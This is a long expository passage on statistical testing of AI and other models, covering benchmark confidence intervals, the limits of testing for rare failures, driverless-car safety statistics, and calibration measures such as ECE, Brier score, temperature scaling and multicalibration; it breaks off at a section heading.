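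Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared three ways of calculating intervals, and NIST's *New Report* summarises the comparison for GPQA-Diamond. The simplest way averages the question scores and divides their standard deviation by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. This makes the interval much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions when the claim concerns only a fixed set. It is valid for generalized accuracy, though testers can gain precision by running each question more often. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model "beats" another may be true for the benchmark's questions but unproven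 for others.

The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates an underlying ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version,

ln(chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong answer) = ability − difficulty.

This version assumes that question difficulties are independent draws from a normal distribution, that each question has the same difficulty for every language model, and that repeated answers to a question are independent once ability and difficulty are known. If these assumptions are badly wrong, the narrow intervals will be wrong too. NIST acknowledges that the method needs more assumptions than plain averages do, but notes that testers can check some of them against the data.

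The method also separates *B* from *W*. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent within each question and varied more from question to question, like the steady model above. On the logic task, they were closer to the erratic one. For GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties had little to do with how hard the question writers thought the questions were. People and language models may find different things hard, or the writers may have judged badly.

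The interval for generalized accuracy treats the benchmark as a random sample from a wider population of "similar questions", but most benchmark makers write or collect questions without drawing them from any defined population. No formula can determine which questions count as similar. The X-ray model at least has a real population, the patients of the clinics.

### No failures in *n* cases

Some claims concern failures so rare that a test may not produce any. For these, testers can reuse the calculation that Yang and colleagues made for overlooked requirements. If a model makes a serious error with probability *p* on each case, the largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of *n* faultless cases satisfies

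*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

This *p* is the upper 95% limit. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the testers can claim an error rate below 1%. They need about 30,000 such cases to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

One failure raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so testers who allow for one failure would need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. They can't avoid this by repairing the fault and continuing the test, because the repaired model is a new model and may have new faults.

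The right cases can also be hard to find. To claim that the X-ray model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients with tuberculosis, its makers would need to test it on X-rays from 3,000 such patients without a miss. If 5% of the clinics' patients have tuberculosis, finding those 3,000 means examining 60,000 patients and applying the reference standard to each.

### Why tests cannot reach the lowest rates

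Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli doubt that testers could often afford more than ten copies.

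Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts. The first is to record how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding only the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But nobody can establish that the failures are independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. The same doubt applies to a vote among three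 X-ray models trained on similar images.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. An X-ray reader fits this exception because a computer could process 30,000 images quickly. The limiting factor is obtaining the correct answers for all 30,000 images. Butler and Finelli also mention that checking the answers can make a test slower than real operation.

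Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from the failure data of a command and control system, which show diminishing returns from testing. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times. Testing reveals the frequent faults early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

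An obvious reply is that nobody judges a program by its test alone. Engineers also know who built it, by what methods, and how earlier versions performed. Littlewood and Strigini take this seriously and use Bayesian statistics, which combines prior belief with new data. In a simple case of their formula, the prior belief counts as *b* hours of earlier failure-free running. After *t*₀ further hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

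(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*).

With no prior evidence, *b* is zero, and a system that completes a test without failure has a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. If the prior evidence is worth a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the observer gets a 50% chance of another 1,001,000 failure-free hours, nearly all of which come from the prior.

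So the reply is correct, but it depends on prior evidence, which is seldom strong enough. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the expected chance that the next system meets its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining such a record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not dramatically. They see more promise in designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for instance, did not let engineers assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

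In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the money available, and faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough simulated cases, doubts about the test oracle begin to matter more than the number of cases. They also wanted engineers to count evidence that a program is perfect, such as a proof, because a program without faults never fails. The makers of the X-ray model cannot use this argument because the model has already missed 14 patients.

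### Miles driven by driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known case of this problem. Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate such a rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when they wrote. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

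Ten years later the mileage is no longer hypothetical. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers over the same distance on similar streets:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human estimate, per million miles | Reduction |
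|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The lower row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human estimate is right, even the upper end would be an 85% reduction. Sampling error is therefore no longer the main worry for serious injuries.

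At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just support a claim of improvement. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. According to Waymo (2026), its cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take over 40 years. The same update reports that Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. This is weak evidence that Waymo is safer, because a driver exactly as safe as the average person would have had none 30% of the time.

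These results come from a service that was already carrying passengers, so they do not refute Kalra and Paddock. Miles driven by earlier versions of the software count as evidence for later versions only if the later versions are at least as safe.

The comparison with human drivers is now the larger source of uncertainty. Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It cannot easily put a confidence interval on that estimate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. Its researchers first judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS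 study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's cars are compared with an average human driver, and that this average includes people in old cars and people who aren't paying attention. They think the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. To answer that objection, researchers would need to compare Waymo's cars with attentive people driving modern cars on the same streets, rather than record more miles.

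## Checking whether stated probabilities come true

Sensitivity and specificity depend only on which cases a model flags. But the invented X-ray model also gives each image a probability of tuberculosis, and its makers flag every image above a cut-off. A doctor who sees the probabilities may want to isolate a patient at 95% until the laboratory result arrives, and send a patient at 40% home to wait. That makes sense only if about 95% of patients given a 95% probability have the disease, so the testers have to check the probabilities as well as the flags.

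### What calibration means

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define calibration formally. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives for case *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* that it gives,

E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v*.

The left side is the share of diseased patients among all those whose stated probability is *v*.

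Engineers use "calibration" differently for instruments. To calibrate a weighing scale, they put a known weight on it, compare the reading with that weight and adjust the scale. Testers have no such known value for a probability, because a patient either has tuberculosis or doesn't. If the model gives a patient an 80% probability of tuberculosis and the patient is healthy, the probability may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy, so testers can only judge the probabilities over a whole group of patients.

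Calibration appeals to testers who have no specification because they can write the requirement in one line, whether the model predicts disease or rain. They can check it using only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, without any rule about inputs such as pixels. Calibration is only a partial specification, since two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Errors in the reference standard distort this check too.

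Calibration also makes a model easier to use. Gopalan and Hu imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If this person knows the true probability of rain, the best rule is to take the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. The same rule is also best for a forecast that is calibrated but less informative than the true probability. With a miscalibrated forecast, the right cut-off might be 5% or 20%, and the user would have to work that out from past results.

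### Drawing the reliability diagram

To check calibration, the testers record the probability for every case in the test set, group cases with similar probabilities, and compare each group's average probability with the share of cases that turned out true. The invented X-ray model gives only three different values, so the groups are obvious:

| Stated probability | X-rays | Expected cases | Actual cases | Observed frequency |
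|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,634 | 16.3 | 14 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 25% |
| 95% | 166 | 157.7 | 136 | 82% |

The makers flag the lower two rows, which contain the 186 hits and the 180 false alarms. Most real models give a different probability for almost every case, so testers sort the cases into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%.

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. The X-ray model's lowest point is almost on the diagonal, but the other two are further below it than chance could plausibly explain. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so it helps to print the counts beside the points.

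The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of cases in bin *k*, *p*ₖ their average stated probability and *o*ₖ the observed frequency. For the X-ray model,

ECE ≈ 0.817 × 0.001 + 0.100 × 0.150 + 0.083 × 0.131 ≈ 0.027.

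The average error is only 2.7 percentage points mainly because 82% of the images are in the bottom group, where the probabilities are nearly right. In the top group, the model gives 95% and is right 82% of the time. A doctor who relies on the 95% would expect about 8 healthy people among the 166 patients in this group, but there are 30. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and is 15 points here.

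### A useless model with a perfect ECE

Suppose another model assigns every image a 10% probability of tuberculosis, whatever the image shows. Since 10% of the X-rays in the set show tuberculosis, its stated probability matches the observed frequency and its ECE is 0. It therefore has a better ECE than the real model, even though it can't distinguish patients with tuberculosis from those without it.

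The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, ranks the two models correctly. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² over all cases.

Lower is better. In the real model's top group, each of the 136 diseased patients adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, while each of the 30 healthy ones adds 0.95² ≈ 0.90. Over all 2,000 images, the score is about 0.042. The useless model's score is

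(200 × 0.9² + 1,800 × 0.1²) / 2,000 = 0.09.

The Brier score splits into two parts, which show where the difference comes from. If all the cases in a group have the same stated probability, then

Brier score = sum of (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + sum of (*n*ₖ/*n*)*o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration. The right-hand sum, called the refinement error, measures how much each group mixes diseased and healthy patients, and it would remain even if the makers corrected every probability. The two sums are about 0.004 and 0.038 for the real model, and 0 and 0.09 for the useless one. The real model is less well calibrated, but it separates patients so much better that its total is less than half as large.

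The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If this is *q* and the forecaster gives *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Not every plausible score has this property. If testers used the plain difference |*p* − *y*| instead of its square, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would expect a score of 0.42 for giving 70% and 0.30 for giving 100%, and would do better to exaggerate. Gruber (2024), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, notes that people often use proper scores without knowing it, since the usual loss for training classifiers, the cross-entropy or log loss, is one.

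Testers should therefore compare models by a proper score and use the reliability diagram to find which stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies. A doctor can't judge from a Brier score alone whether to believe a stated 95%, because the score also depends on how hard the cases are. Gopalan and Hu note that a large squared error may mean either that the outcomes are truly random or that they follow a pattern too complex for the model.

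### Why ECE is hard to measure

Another fault of ECE is that the result depends on the choice of bins when a model gives many different probabilities. Suppose a model gives 62% to 100 patients, of whom 72 have the disease, and 68% to another 100, of whom 58 do. The predictions for both groups are off by 10 points. But a bin from 60% to 70% contains all 200 patients. Their average predicted probability is 65%, and 130 of them, also 65%, have the disease, so the bin shows no error.

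The number of bins can reverse comparisons between models. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a small image classifier from different stages of training in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. Switching between 5 and 2,000 bins changed whether the better predictors appeared better or worse calibrated.

Narrow bins keep errors from cancelling out but contain fewer cases, which makes ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 50% to ten cases, the number that turn out true will often be 4 or 7 instead of 5. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 12 percentage points with ten cases in the bin, and about 1.3 points with 1,000. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance errors add up across bins. Lu and colleagues show that a model that gives the true probability for each case can get a worse measured ECE than one that always gives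 50%, because the second model's cases all fall into one large bin.

ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the model. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, half of the cases always turn out true and half never do. A model that gives 50% to all of them has an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 50.1% to the true cases and 49.9% to the others, its ECE is 0.499. Grouping the predictions into equal-width bins doesn't reliably prevent this jump. An odd number of bins puts all the cases in the middle one, so the measured error stays at 0, but an even number puts a boundary at 50% that separates them, and the measured error is 0.499.

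No method of calculation can remove the difficulty entirely. If every case gets a slightly different probability, testers see only one outcome for each value, and they cannot tell whether cases at 50.13% come true half the time or always. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, quantify the problem for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a value *c*, then for any estimation method there are situations in which the average estimate is wrong by *c*(1 − *c*)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. This error is 0.125 when *c* is 50%, and it does not shrink as the number of cases grows. To do better, testers must make an assumption, usually that cases with nearly equal stated probabilities also have nearly equal frequencies. This is often reasonable, but the data can't prove it. The X-ray model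 avoids the problem because it gives only three values, each to many patients.

### Newer measures of calibration

Researchers have proposed several replacements for ECE. Smooth calibration error, which dates from 2008, counts only errors that change gradually with the stated probability. It stays close to 0 in Gopalan and Hu's example with 49.9% and 50.1%. Calibration decision loss, from 2024, measures the most that any user could lose by acting on the probabilities as if they were calibrated, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. It lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE, so an ECE of 0.1 means a worst-case loss between 0.01 and 0.2.

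Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins, called rankECE. The testers sort the cases by stated probability, calculate each case's error (*y* − *p*), multiply it by the next case's error and average the products:

rankECE = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*)(*yᵢ*₊₁ − *pᵢ*₊₁).

If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so their products average about zero. If it gives 95% to a group in which only 82% have the disease, neighbouring errors are negative on average, so the average product is positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared version of ECE, and it can fall far below it only if the miscalibration changes sharply between neighbouring probabilities.

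Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the test data and measure how much it helps on the rest. An imperfect correction can find only part of the miscalibration, so the result is on average a lower bound on the miscalibration. The method can also separate overconfidence, where the model's favoured answer is right less often than stated, from underconfidence.

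Berta and colleagues compared measures by taking the predictions of real classifiers and generating new outcomes from known frequencies, so that they knew the true calibration error. For ordinary ECE with two possible outcomes, most methods that fitted and measured on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. But the recommended version was statistically tied in overall accuracy with plain ECE using bins that each held the same number of cases. It was clearly better only on tasks with more than two possible answers. A tester of a yes-or-no model therefore loses little by using plain ECE with equally filled bins, provided that the bins are large and the report states how many there are.

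Lu and colleagues suggest a smaller change to binned ECE, which is to square the total error in each bin. They prove that distorting the true probabilities then can't improve a model's expected result. But a model that predicts the average for everyone can still do equally well. A perfectly calibrated but useless model will pass any test of calibration alone, so the new measures still need to be used with a score like Brier's.

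### Correcting the probabilities

Makers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. Guo and colleagues popularized one such method in 2017, after finding that the neural networks of that time were often overconfident. On a collection of pictures in 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, an old 5-layer network, closely matched its accuracy. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident.

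Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no model, this amounts to

ln(new *p* / (1 − new *p*)) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*.

A temperature *T* above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them further away. The makers choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on held-back data. Changing *T* doesn't alter the order of the cases by probability or the model's most likely answer for each, so its accuracy stays the same.

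One number can't fix every pattern of errors, including the X-ray model's. With *T* = 2, the model's 95% would become 81%, close to the observed 82%. But its 40% would become 45%, further from the observed 25%, and its 1% would become 9%. The model is overconfident in the top group and underconfident in the middle one, where it gives patients a 60% chance of being healthy but 75% of them are. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the logarithm on the right by one number and adds another. With 0.83 and −0.93, the three values become about 0.9%, 22% and 82%, which fits much better. The makers would also have to adjust their cut-off, or they might stop flagging the middle group.

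This good fit is not yet evidence that the correction works for new patients, because 0.83 and −0.93 come from the same 2,000 images. Replacing the three values with the observed frequencies would make the ECE on these images exactly 0, whatever happened with new patients. The makers should therefore fit the correction on other data and measure the result on the test set. Guo and colleagues allow them to use the development set for the fitting. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, do this and keep a separate test set for evaluation. They also warn that one temperature corrects only average confidence, so a model can remain overconfident about unfamiliar inputs and underconfident about familiar ones.

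Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, fitting each method on one set of predictions and testing it on another. Methods that adjust probabilities smoothly did better than methods that assign one corrected value to each bin. The researchers measured performance by the improvement in a proper score instead of by ECE, because a correction can lower ECE by removing useful differences between cases.

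### Calibration in language models

A language model writes its answers in small pieces of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, testers can use the probability of the token "B" as the model's confidence in that answer. For a longer answer, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product falls as the answer gets longer. It also applies to only one exact wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" get different probabilities although they are the same answer.

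Testers can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. This works even when the company does not release token probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other. Stated confidence matters more to users because they normally see only the text.

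*ConfidenceBench*, from July 2026, tests the stated confidence of 15 models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover physical situations, calculations, exact words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

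| Model or person | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to understate its chance of being right on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave probabilities of either about 25% or more than 80%, and it was often wrong when it gave a high one.

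ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare these scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always gives 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse, but this does not prove that all five are badly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The result for Flash-Lite is more telling, because any model can score 0.25 by giving 50% every time. The stated confidence of Flash-Lite was worse than no information.

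*ConfidenceBench* is small, and the best models look less well calibrated on other tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a test in which models fill gaps in proofs and state their confidence. None was well calibrated. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. Anyone who would accept only the most confident answers would see larger differences between the models. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

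Neither study covers later models such as GPT-6 Astra, and companies seldom publish calibration results themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe this as an illustration, not a full survey. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

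### What later training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people like. After the first stage, token probabilities are usually fairly well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews several studies in which later training made this calibration significantly worse. This is apparently in part because the reward models that score answers during this training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. After this training, the confidence a model states can be better calibrated than its token probabilities, but it also tends to be too high.

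Ordinary benchmarks may add to the problem. Most give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Under a proper scoring rule, a confident wrong answer would score worse than an admission of doubt.

Much of the evidence that later training harms calibration comes from older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and outsiders often lack the token probabilities needed to repeat the comparison on newer ones. Later training does not have to cause this harm. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model based on its confidence, as measured by its own token probabilities. The method improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

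All these results concern questions with a right answer. For a summary or a piece of advice, the calibration figure would measure how well the model predicts the verdict of a human or automated grader.

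## What a calibrated model can still get wrong

Suppose the makers of the invented X-ray model have corrected its probabilities, and new cases from the same clinics confirm the correction. About 82% of the patients who now get a probability of 82% turn out to have tuberculosis. The testers only compared the stated probability with the average outcome in a large group of patients at those clinics, so a doctor can't conclude from the test that every patient given 82% has an 82% chance of the disease.

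### Different patients with the same probability

In an invented example, a model gives each of 200 patients a 50% chance of having tuberculosis. Of the 100 who have had it before, 80 have it again. Of the other 100, 20 have it. The model is perfectly calibrated because 100 of the 200 patients have the disease, but its prediction is 30 percentage points away from the true rate in both groups. A doctor who isolates only patients with a predicted risk of 70% or more would send all 200 home, including the group in which 80% are ill.

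A calibrated model can give the right answer as often as any model could and still give the wrong probability for every case. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) constructs such a model. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of disease to two equal groups of patients, whose true chances are 55% and 85%. The model is calibrated because the true chances average 70%, and it loses no accuracy because "diseased" is the best guess for every patient.

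### Calibration in many groups at once

A model that is calibrated separately for patients with and without a history of the disease can still have the same problem inside each group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a bank whose model gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a mortgage. If this figure is the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated for the community, but members who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than those who wouldn't. Calibration in every possible subset would protect the members who would repay, but it would require practically perfect predictions.

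Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a compromise called multicalibration. The makers choose a large collection of groups, which may overlap. A simple rule applied to the recorded data, such as a combination of four attributes, decides who belongs to each group. Let *p*(*x*) be the stated probability for case *x* and *q*(*x*) the true one. The model is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group *G* and every stated value *v*,

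|E[*q*(*x*) | *x* in *G*, *p*(*x*) = *v*] − *v*| ≤ α,

apart from combinations with very few cases. To build such a model, a program looks for a group and a stated value where the average is off by more than α, shifts the probabilities of those cases, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the example above, it would move one group from 50% towards 20% and the other towards 80%.

The number of cases that this method needs grows at most in proportion to

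log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups is therefore cheap in data, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the bound. Precision is expensive, because halving α multiplies the bound by about 45. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. Computing time is a separate problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, no method can keep it from growing substantially with the number of groups in the worst case.

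They also prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. Starting from any model, the makers can get a multicalibrated one whose expected squared error is at most 6α higher. With α = 0.01, that limit is 0.06, which is more than the X-ray model's Brier score, so the guarantee is weak for a model that is already good. However, the proof shows that the procedure makes the probabilities more accurate if it changes them a lot.

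Testers who only want to check calibration within groups still need enough cases in each. The X-ray model put 166 images in its top group. If 3% of those patients are children, the testers have about five children to check whether the model's highest probability is accurate for children. They should also choose the groups before they see the outcomes, because anyone who searches afterwards will find some group that did worse than predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that the model's predictions may be poor for that group, or the result may be due to chance. If nobody recorded which patients had previously had tuberculosis, testers could not separate the two groups in the example.

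### Measuring the variation that remains

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same stated probability. They call this the grouping loss. If *o* is the observed frequency among all cases given *p*, the expected Brier score has three parts:

E[(*p* − *o*)²] + E[(*o* − *q*)²] + E[*q*(1 − *q*)].

The first part is miscalibration, the second is grouping loss, and the third is error that no model could remove. The refinement error described earlier is the sum of the second and third. If all patients in the same group in the example have the same chance, the parts are 0, 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. More than a third of the model's Brier score of 0.25 is therefore avoidable error that a calibration test can't detect.

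Nobody can observe *q* for a single patient, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues can estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar stated probabilities and use half of them to find a split into regions where the outcomes differ. They then use the other half to measure how much the outcome frequencies vary between those regions, and subtract the variation that chance and binning would produce anyway. In the example, splitting the patients by their history would reveal the whole 0.09, while splitting them by height might reveal nothing. A high estimate is a reason to reject a model, but a low one may only mean that the method found a poor split.

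Researchers tested 15 image classifiers on 30,000 pictures in unusual styles, such as paintings, tattoos and origami, and found substantial grouping loss in most of them. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was still strongly overconfident on some pictures and underconfident on others even after a correction had calibrated it overall. Such corrections adjust all cases with the same stated probability in the same way, so they can't fix overconfidence in some of those cases and underconfidence in others. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the classifiers showed little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss only for topics it had not been trained on.

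### Passing the test without knowledge

A model can be calibrated and still be useless. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, a model that gives every X-ray a 10% probability of the disease is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the patients who have it from those who don't. Building this model requires only the overall rate of tuberculosis among the patients. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who receives regular feedback can become calibrated without knowing even that rate in advance.

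In Foster and Vohra's setting, a forecaster announces a chance of rain every day and then sees whether it rains. The forecaster knows nothing about the weather, which may be controlled by an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it appeared seven years after the first technical report.

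*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple trick for passing an easier test, which requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. The forecaster starts with 50%, then gives 100% whenever the forecasts so far have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. The errors never add up to more than half a day in either direction, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days. This holds even if every forecast after the first is completely wrong, with rain whenever the forecast is 0% and no rain whenever it is 100%.

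A full calibration test would expose this trick, because it checks the days with a forecast of 100% separately. In fact, no fixed rule can always pass such a test. An opponent who knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. The forecaster therefore has to leave part of the choice to chance, and the opponent has to decide on the weather without knowing the exact forecast. Hart's proof that this is enough treats the situation as a game:

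1. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may give only multiples of 10%. The opponent wants a large calibration error and the forecaster a small one.
2. Suppose that the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any random choices in it. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%.
3. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck would add about 5 points at most, so it would rain on 60% to 80% of them. The error would be no more than 10 points.
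4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which both players may randomise. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, then a single strategy is good enough against all of them.

The forecaster can use that single strategy without knowing anything about the opponent. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/*N*. So 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of 10 percentage points, and a million days, or about 2,700 years, are enough for 1 percentage point.

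### Which tests ignorance can pass

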